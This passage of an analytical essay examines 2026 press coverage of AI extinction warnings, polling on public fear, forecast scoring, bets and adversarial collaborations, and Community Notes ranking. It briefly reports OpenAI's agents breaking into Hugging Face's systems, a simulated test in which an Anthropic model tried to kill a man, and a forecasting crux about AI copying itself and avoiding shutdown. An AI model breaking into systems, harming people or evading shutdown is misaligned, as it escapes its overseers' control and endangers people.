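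### How good was the coverage?

A few articles show what coverage was possible on the same day with the same facts, but not what the average reader saw.

Stanciuc (2026) wrote the best of these articles, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, which was accurate about both men. She warned that Coxon's argument was "more specific than the summary suggests" and explained that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Her article appeared the morning after he resigned, so a tight deadline does not excuse less accurate coverage.

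Most of the errors were small changes that made the story more dramatic. paddo's summary says Hubinger put the risk of extinction at over 10% "this decade", a mistake also made in the Los Angeles Times' summary. If a 10% risk over ten years were spread evenly, about 3% would fall before the end of 2029. The Free Press Journal's headline calls Coxon a whistleblower, a label he rejects because he revealed no secrets. The article itself reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, which readers of the headline would hardly expect.

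Nobody could check whether Hubinger's estimate was well calibrated, but reporters could explain what sort of number it was. Axios explained that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. It then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison shows why the number alarmed people, but an aircraft maker can base its estimate on test flights and past accidents, and Hubinger had no such record.

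The press also made near-term forecasts, which are easier to check. Bode says the New York Times told listeners that Coxon's act would "change everything". He replies that nothing changed and that no regulation in the public interest will be passed. Both are very confident claims about politics made within weeks of the event.

The debate suffered most in its depth. The Fox News column asked why the companies "don't hit the brakes on their own" if they are so worried. Coxon had raised and answered that question in the thread six days earlier, and Stanciuc had explained the answer, which was that each company expects a less careful rival to take the lead if it stops. A columnist might reasonably find this unconvincing, but asking the question again as though nobody had answered it set the debate back. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, thought the coverage left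 people "uncomfortably short on answers".

The coverage also represented expert opinion poorly. Hindustan Times describes a fight between "accelerationists" and researchers who want to slow down, which leaves no obvious place for LeCun or for the quarter of AI researchers who put the risk at 1% or less. A reader might conclude that only people with something to sell doubt the danger. Tenbarge distorts opinion in the other direction by saying that apocalyptic talk from the industry is "based on literally nothing". Hinton no longer works for an AI company, and most of the academics in AI Impacts' surveys had nothing to promote.

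### What pollsters asked

Polls taken after the episode seem to show a frightened public. Before comparing them with earlier polls, one has to look at the questions.

YouGov has the longest series. Its *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asked 20,810 Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. That November, YouGov found 18% and 25%. A late 2024 survey with the same wording, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, found 36% very or somewhat concerned. In early 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned.

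Other pollsters asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Public First polled 2,064 Americans for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, less than a week after Coxon's post. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk.

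| Date | What the poll asked about | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| November 2023 | Same question | 43% |
| Late 2024 | Same question | 36% |
| October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Early 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
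| September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |

The polls offered different answers to choose from, so the last column can't show whether fear rose from 36% to 63% in under two years, or from 53% to 63% in one. Suppose a woman always thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will destroy humanity. She might tell one pollster that she is somewhat concerned, another that it is not very likely, and a third that the risk is moderate. The first and third polls would count her among the worried, and the second wouldn't. If the Politico figure included only Americans who said that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain, it would be 37%, and fear would seem to have fallen since October 2025.

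The question about concern also mixes how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can sensibly be very concerned.

Headlines about the Politico poll removed most of these distinctions. The word "terrified" in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) hardly fits the 26% who chose "moderate risk", and without them there is no majority. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), was accurate, but the line below it said that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk", which understates the fears of the 37% who chose a stronger answer.

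### Attention, belief and understanding

News coverage can change what people think about, what they think is true, and how well they understand it. Suppose three people all put the risk of extinction at 10% in August 2026. By October, the issue has become more salient to the first, meaning it comes to mind more easily and matters more in her decisions. She still says 10%, but now wants to know every candidate's policy on AI. The second has changed his belief to 30% because a headline frightened him, but he can't give a reason for the higher estimate. The third understands the issue better. She still says 10% and pays no more attention than before, but she can now explain why the companies race each other and what Hubinger's estimate covers.

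The evidence is strongest for a change in salience. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. There is no August figure for comparison, because the companies had not yet made that call together, but few stories about AI policy have probably reached so many people.

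In a discussion at The Argument before the episode, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make the public care more about AI and worried that it would take a crisis. Something like a crisis had already happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face, but it attracted much less attention than Coxon's resignation. Perhaps people find it easier to follow a person who gives up a job than a technical report about a security breach. That would fit the general complaint about media incentives, but in this case the resignation also drew attention to the breach, because Coxon cited it as a warning.

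It is harder to show that beliefs changed. The best comparison uses a question that Reuters/Ipsos had asked periodically since March. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but with 1,277 respondents in September and a similar number in August, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The question is also about AI's impact today, so someone could become convinced that AI will kill everyone without changing their answer.

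Longer trends are also a reason for caution about attributing changes in opinion to a single month's news. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has barely moved since, and was 52% in June 2026. The first wave of extinction warnings came in 2023, but so did most people's first experience of ChatGPT, and the survey can't separate their effects.

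Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published after Coxon's post, reported 61% and 44%. Some of that gap probably opened before the episode, because in early 2026 Democrats were already more worried than Republicans about technology ending humanity, by 46% to 37%. If the September coverage did raise concern, it seems to have done so mainly among people already inclined to distrust the industry or the president who defended it.

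Whether the public is too alarmed about AI depends on whether one looks at the most worried people or the least worried. About one in six Americans told Politico's pollster that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while only about one in twenty AI researchers put the risk at 70% or more. The public and researchers look more alike in the share who see little risk. Public First asked the same question in six Western countries, and between 22% and 33% of people in each saw a very low risk or none, according to the Ukrainian-language news site Irtafax. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but near-certainty of doom seems more common among the public than among researchers.

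SmarterArticles finds it puzzling that most Americans say AI may destroy humanity but keep using chatbots, which 85% of users in the Yahoo poll found at least somewhat helpful. The answers may be shallow, since telling a pollster that humanity is doomed has no consequences for the respondent. But sincere believers might also keep using chatbots, because quitting would mean losing the help and would make almost no difference to whether AI kills everyone. Voting or campaigning on the issue would be a better test of how seriously people take their answers.

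None of these polls measured understanding. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and worried people may read more about AI. Tenbarge received many messages from anxious readers, some of whom couldn't see why an industry would say it was working towards human extinction. Coxon had addressed this question in his thread, so at least some of the audience had received the warning without his explanation.

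A pollster could measure understanding cheaply by asking people what period Hubinger's 10% covers, whether most AI researchers would give a higher or lower figure, and why companies that fear AI keep building it. Someone who could answer all three questions would have learned more from the episode than someone who had only become frightened.

### Do extinction stories distract from other harms?

Bode and Tenbarge both think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Bode mentions pollution and harm to workers, and Tenbarge mentions sexualised deepfakes and disinformation. Many researchers made the same complaint in 2023. Their argument sounds plausible because attention is limited, but stories about one danger of a technology might also make people more alert to its other dangers.

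Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. In all three experiments, people worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risk.

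These results are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about biased or fraudulent uses of AI. They also show that such headlines can raise concern by themselves. The polls of September 2026 can't establish this because so much else happened that month. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from weeks of coverage, and participants who report more concern haven't necessarily learned anything about the arguments.

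The Seismic Foundation's research found a similar order of priorities, with existential risk ranked lowest among people's concerns about AI. This is compatible with the 53% who called the destruction of humanity likely, because the questions measure different things. A person can think extinction fairly likely and still rank it below losing her job, especially if she expects extinction to come long after she retires. A ranking can also change without any change in beliefs. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), Britons chose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share that included AI rose by ten points after the first wave of warnings, but some of those people may simply have thought of AI more readily than before.

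Concern about at least one present harm grew during the same period. In an Associated Press poll published on 16 September, about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Democrats also seem to be the voters whose fear of extinction grew most. This doesn't prove that either concern caused the other, but if fear of extinction had distracted people from the environment, one would expect concern about the environment to have fallen.

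A narrower version of the complaint could still be true, and experiments on readers can't test it. Newspapers have a limited number of reporters and Congress can hold a limited number of hearings, so extinction could take time away from other harms even if every reader cares about both. Policy after the first wave of warnings shows little sign of this, since President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. For September 2026, a researcher could count the articles and hearings on these subjects in the weeks before and after Coxon's post.

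## Remedies that change what speakers are rewarded for

In September 2026, Bode predicted that no AI regulation in the public interest would pass, but he gave neither a deadline nor a probability. He can say it is too early to judge if he is wrong, and few people will remember if he is right. People who want speakers to gain from being right and lose from being wrong usually suggest scoring their forecasts, getting them to bet, or making opponents work together.

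### Forecasts on the record

The Brier score of a single forecast is

(forecast − outcome)²

Suppose ten commentators all believe that outcome A is 80% likely. If those who name the correct outcome share the credit, one or two of the ten do best by naming B. Now suppose each commentator instead receives a Brier score that doesn't depend on what the others say. This score is the squared difference between the probability the commentator gave and the outcome, which is recorded as 1 or 0, so lower is better.

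| Stated chance of A | Score if A happens | Score if B happens | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A commentator who says 80% expects 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. She would expect 0.20 if she claimed to be certain of A, and 0.80 if she claimed to be certain of B. In general, someone who believes p and says q expects a score of

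p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She can't change the first part, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second part is zero only if she says what she believes, so she does best by being honest.

Honest forecasts earn better scores only on average, though. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, someone who said 100% has a four-in-five chance of scoring better on that question than someone who said 80%. After five independent questions like this, the overconfident forecaster still has a 33% chance of being ahead, and after ten an 11% chance. A show that scored each guest once would usually reward overconfidence. A show that gave a prize only to the year's best forecaster would usually do the same, because its guests would again be trying to beat one another.

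Speakers can also avoid being scored by not giving a number. Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts with a verdict on each, rates this as mostly false but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The collection also includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, so McLau gets a bad Brier score, 0.36, while Musk gets none, even though McLau's forecast was more useful.

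Sceptics can be just as vague. One published *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) to have a public record to point to if proved right. The first prediction is that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027. This sets a deadline, but people could still disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face was particularly scary.

### How AI 2027 did

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Ten months later, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

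| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories to stop that topic from dominating. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%. To their credit, they chose the method that made their scenario look worse, but forecasters who grade themselves won't always do that.

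A grader can reach very different results on one of the measures, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates this length. Progress was 66% of the pace in a graph that accompanied AI 2027, but the graph contained an error, and progress was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model. A hostile critic could honestly quote the first figure, and a loyal fan could honestly quote the second.

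Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but these predictions are weaker evidence. They admit that some were easy because they were already true at publication. One reader objected that they predicted companies would update their models "frequently" without specifying how often. Another, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

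The grading gave them a reason to revise their expectations. At 65% of the original pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Readers can see the error and the correction in the same place, which is rare with pundits.

None of this shows whether superintelligence would kill anyone. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, even the link between short-term scores and the date of human-level AI is loose. Someone may expect human-level AI to take a long time because she thinks test scores will rise slowly, or because she thinks high scores mean little. A rapid rise in scores would undermine only the first reason.

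Some researchers also object to asking for a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET thinks AI risk is similar, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance, and suggests giving a lower and an upper figure. An expert who says "between 1% and 50%" may well be describing her knowledge more honestly than one who says 10%. But a wide enough range is almost impossible to prove wrong, so this advice suits questions about extinction better than questions about next year, where a host can score the forecasts.

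### Whether anyone looks at the scores

Scores can change what speakers say only if audiences, editors or employers look at them. By March 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading had 113 likes and 25 comments on the blog of their organisation, the AI Futures Project. An earlier post about superhuman AIs competing for control had fewer likes (71) but more comments (44), so the blog's regular readers seem to take some interest in scores. Likes undercount readers, but the grading still seems to have reached only a small part of the audience for AI 2027, which spread much further than its authors had expected.

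A good forecasting record can attract attention when someone advertises it. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, opened with Kokotajlo's predictions from 2021 about the next five years and said, "He got it all right." It then listed several things he got wrong, such as AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy three years sooner than he expected. But people mostly advertise good records, so an audience that relies on introductions like this will see few bad ones.

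A popular show could easily score its guests' forecasts. The producer would write them down and read them back when the guest returned, and listeners might enjoy hearing well-known people face their old predictions. Finding guests who agree to be scored is harder. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that it is worth giving specific ones even when each is unlikely. Guests who follow his example risk embarrassment, which they can avoid by going on a show that keeps no records. Hosts will probably keep scores only if their listeners start to distrust guests who refuse to be scored.

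### Betting on the end of the world

People can ignore a bad score more easily than a lost bet. But nobody can bet on extinction in the usual way, because a person who predicted it correctly could not collect the winnings.

Someone who bets that AI will end the world cannot collect after winning, so when Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) made such a bet in January 2017, Caplan, the optimist, paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. If AI that nobody controls has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the $100 in the meantime.

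Caplan therefore doubles his money in 13 years if the world survives, a return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year above inflation. He described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below this level.

The economist Scott Sumner asked how this differs from an ordinary loan. It hardly does, because nobody would repay the bank either if the world ended. Someone who wants money now should therefore choose whichever loan has the lower interest rate, however likely she thinks extinction is. The bet shows that the two men disagree, but it gives very little information about how much they disagree.

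The bet with Caplan is particularly weak evidence of Yudkowsky's p(doom). Yudkowsky explained in the comments that it did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, so Yudkowsky half-jokingly wanted Caplan's luck to be on the side of human survival. The terms are also narrower than most definitions of p(doom), because Caplan wins if any biological humans still live on the Earth's surface, even if AI has killed nearly everyone.

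A larger bet shows other problems. In 2024, Vasco Grilo announced in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he had given €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation. Colbourn thought he had a roughly even chance of never having to pay. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million.

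The implied return is about 21% a year above inflation, so critics told Colbourn to borrow from a bank instead. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and that he mainly wanted to show how serious he was. The bet may have worked as publicity, since the post drew a long discussion and several offers of further bets. But one commenter thought it slightly bad for people to present a bet as a statement of belief when they hope to recover the loss through publicity for their cause.

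Grilo also had to trust Colbourn to pay. Colbourn had offered his house as security but learned that the contract would probably not be enforceable. Grilo calculated that receiving 60% of the money would be enough to beat investing in shares, and he expected to receive 90%. Another commenter argued that a person who truly expects the world to end in four years has little reason to save for a repayment, so the most sincere pessimists may be the riskiest people to bet with.

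Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Colbourn also accepted the terms of Yudkowsky's bet in 2026. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation in 2030. Caplan adds that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met one who claims to do so. This is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of imminent doom, but it has little force against Hinton or Hubinger, because a person who puts the risk at 10% over a decade has a 90% chance of living with the debt. Colbourn wanted the money for campaigning, which is a sensible use for someone who thinks doom is likely but avoidable.

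Investors face a similar problem. According to *Betting on AI risk*, people who expect AI to end the world commonly give two answers when asked why they don't bet on it in the markets. Some say they did, by buying Nvidia shares, and others say markets can't price such an event. But buying Nvidia is a bet that AI will be powerful and profitable, and an optimist would make the same bet.

### Bets on something people will live to see

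Betting on what AI will be able to do is easier. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, made such a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

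At these odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of succeeding (20,000 / 22,000). Marcus should accept if he puts the chance below 91%, so readers can infer from the odds that Brundage was very confident, but little about how confident Marcus was. Marcus and Brundage later added a note warning readers about this. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

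Three of the ten tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. AI that managed the other seven would still need one of these to reach the threshold of eight, and a panel of judges with broad discretion would decide whether it had succeeded. Marcus could therefore win even if AI had become better than most people at nearly everything on the list. Even then, the bet would have forced both men to say in advance what they would count as general intelligence.

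Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, bet on something closer to risk. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's economic output in any year through 2044 is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level. Otherwise he pays $1,000, so he breaks even if the chance of either outcome is one in six. Quadrupling by 2044 would take growth of about 7% a year. The bet can pay out after a disaster that people survive, but Karnofsky would also win after a boom, so a win might not be evidence of whether AI is dangerous. Caplan also judges the outcome, although he is a party to the bet.

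Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who expected more gradual progress, spent many hours looking for something to bet on. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave AI a more than 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Longterm Wiki records that he won the bet. A forecast of exactly 16% would have a Brier score of 0.71, which is worse than the score for a forecast of 50%. Yudkowsky won because a bet rewards a forecaster for being closer than the opponent, and Christiano had thought gold even less likely.

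Popular shows have more reason to adopt bets than any of the other remedies, because a bet gives them conflict, a deadline and a reason for a second episode. Even an offer to bet can make a headline. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, published in Fortune, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his claims about artificial general intelligence. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor raised a similar offer to $10 million two years later. But offers this large attract attention whether or not anyone accepts. A host who wanted better forecasts would ask guests for many $50 bets on specific events in the coming year. These would make duller headlines, but after a few seasons they would show which guests tend to be right.

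### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Bets settle disagreements without explaining them. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design and carry out a study together, which makes it harder for either side to pick a test that suits it. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

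Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and by video, and revising their forecasts. They also looked for cruxes, which here meant questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
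|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

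Each group changed its estimate by about a fifth. The concerned group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if one did, and the concerned group would become less worried if years of progress passed without such a finding. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which debaters often argue about, were not strong cruxes for either group.

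Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why views barely moved, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups mostly agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

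Readers disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One argued that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than pointing out that such a break has never happened. Another agreed but said that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade superforecasters is a strong sign that it is wrong too. It's true that a good reason for making a long argument doesn't make the argument reliable, but the second reader's reply would be stronger if superforecasters had a track record on unprecedented events.

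Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers changed their minds. Following peers may be sensible, since they can have good reasons, but a participant who was privately persuaded might also wait for colleagues to move first. The concerned experts probably had more social ties to one another than a random group would, because they were suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement.

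The larger tournament that preceded this project had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, did little to change the forecasts of specialists or superforecasters. A peer-reviewed account of the smaller project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025. Since 80 hours of work barely changed the sceptics' estimate, a two-hour podcast is unlikely to change it. But the participants answered in 2023, and the sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. The same 22 people would be worth surveying again after the break-in at Hugging Face.

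### When opponents write together

Other researchers have tried to find out what opponents agree on. In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Members of the two teams debated several times. In July, several of them attended a two-day workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

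The result was Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that both teams signed that November. It lists eleven points of agreement. Both teams thought that AI in early 2029 would probably not yet match top human experts in all areas and might still fail to book a flight to Paris reliably. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should have to disclose their safety measures. They disagree mainly about whether AI that automates AI research would improve explosively or run into obstacles in the outside world.

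This helps explain why scoring and betting have achieved so little in the argument about extinction. If both sides expect much the same things until 2029, short-term forecasts can show who is careful but not who is right about the long run. The two teams said they were still working on measures that would show early on which of their predicted futures was happening.

Opponents can also make the same mistake. In their joint essay, they predicted that in early 2029 AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently. Ten months after the essay appeared, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof holds up and the model worked without much human help, the prediction already looks doubtful. A joint essay at least makes a shared mistake easy for readers to notice.

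Experience in other fields suggests that better understanding is a more realistic aim than agreement. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said that someone had changed their beliefs, about a quarter said that nobody had, and the rest gave more complicated answers. Most found the work harder than usual but the results better. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". These answers are probably too favourable, because no scholar who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

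### Rules a debate show could use

No popular show can ask its guests for 80 hours. But a host could borrow several practices from these projects:

1. Before recording, ask each speaker which claim would most change their estimate if it proved false, and build the debate around the answers.
2. Agree on what counts as a catastrophe, by what date, and whether the estimates assume that governments and companies respond to warnings.
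3. Have each speaker restate the other's case until the other accepts the summary.
4. Ask each speaker what they expect to see in the next year or two, and read the answers back later.

The first rule will often produce two cruxes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. A debate about only one group's questions would not address the other group's main reason for its view.

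The second rule can resolve an apparent disagreement. Suppose one speaker says AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone if nobody acts, and another says the risk is 2% because people will act. They may agree about both the danger and the response, but a host who asks only for a p(doom) would not find that out.

Restating the other side's case can reveal gaps that both speakers have missed. The concerned group began the summary of its own view by saying that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. One reader noticed that the sceptics had left this point out of their summary of the same view, although they had spent weeks on the arguments.

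Restating an opponent's view also suits long shows. Shapira already spends much of his time on it, and viewers may enjoy waiting to see whether a guest accepts a rival's summary. It works badly in clips, because an editor could isolate a sceptic's fair summary of the case for doom and present it as the sceptic's own opinion.

Agreeing on the cruxes in advance is riskier for a producer. A phone call before the recording is quick, but it may show that two famous opponents expect much the same over the next few years, as the July 2025 workshop did. A producer who had sold the episode as a fight would then have a reason to skip the call next time or find a more extreme guest. A more patient producer could ask the two what they expect after 2030, a period about which Kapoor's and Kokotajlo's teams still disagreed wildly.

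## Remedies that change what is selected and shown

A host who builds a debate around cruxes still has to reach listeners through feeds and headlines, where platforms and editors favour whatever draws replies and clicks. Both could select for other qualities. For platforms, the best-tested proposal is bridging-based ranking, which promotes content that people who usually disagree with one another both approve of.

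### How Community Notes chooses a note

The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, set out how it predicts each rating:

rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

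The constant is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and the rater term is higher for people who rate generously. Viewpoints are numbers that the system infers from past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. If a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note term is the helpfulness that the other terms don't account for. X shows a note to everyone only if its note term is at least 0.40.

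Suppose a post says that an Anthropic model tried to murder a man. One volunteer writes a sarcastic note: "Doomer propaganda. The victim was imaginary." Another writes a plain one: "This happened in a simulation designed to test the model. No real person was in danger." Of the 100 raters, 80 are sceptical about AI risk (viewpoint +1) and 20 are worried about it (viewpoint −1).

| | Sarcastic note | Plain note |
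|---|---|---|
| Sceptics who find it helpful | 100% | 70% |
| Worried raters who find it helpful | 0% | 70% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 80% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint | +0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

The sarcastic note would win a simple vote. But if the constant is 0.2 and the rater terms are zero, a viewpoint of 0.5 and a note term of 0.3 fit its ratings exactly, predicting 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for sceptics and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for worried raters. Shared opinion therefore accounts for much of its support. The plain note gets a higher note term because its support is the same on both sides, so shared opinion can't explain any of it. The real system attributes even more support to shared opinion where it can, because it penalises large note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoints.

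The example assumes that a rater's viewpoint reflects opinions about AI. In practice, X gives each rater a single number. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), this is meant to avoid overfitting (mistaking noise in the data for a pattern). If that number mostly separates the political left from the right, a note that AI sceptics in both parties liked could count as bridging even if everyone worried about AI rejected it.

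### Fast enough, and often enough?

Community notes reduce sharing once they appear. In a randomised test at Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet those posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of posts that had spread in the same way up to that point but never received one.

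Reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared on a post, but by only 12% over the post's whole life. The study's counts imply that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened before the note appeared. Only 17% of the posts in the study ever displayed a note.

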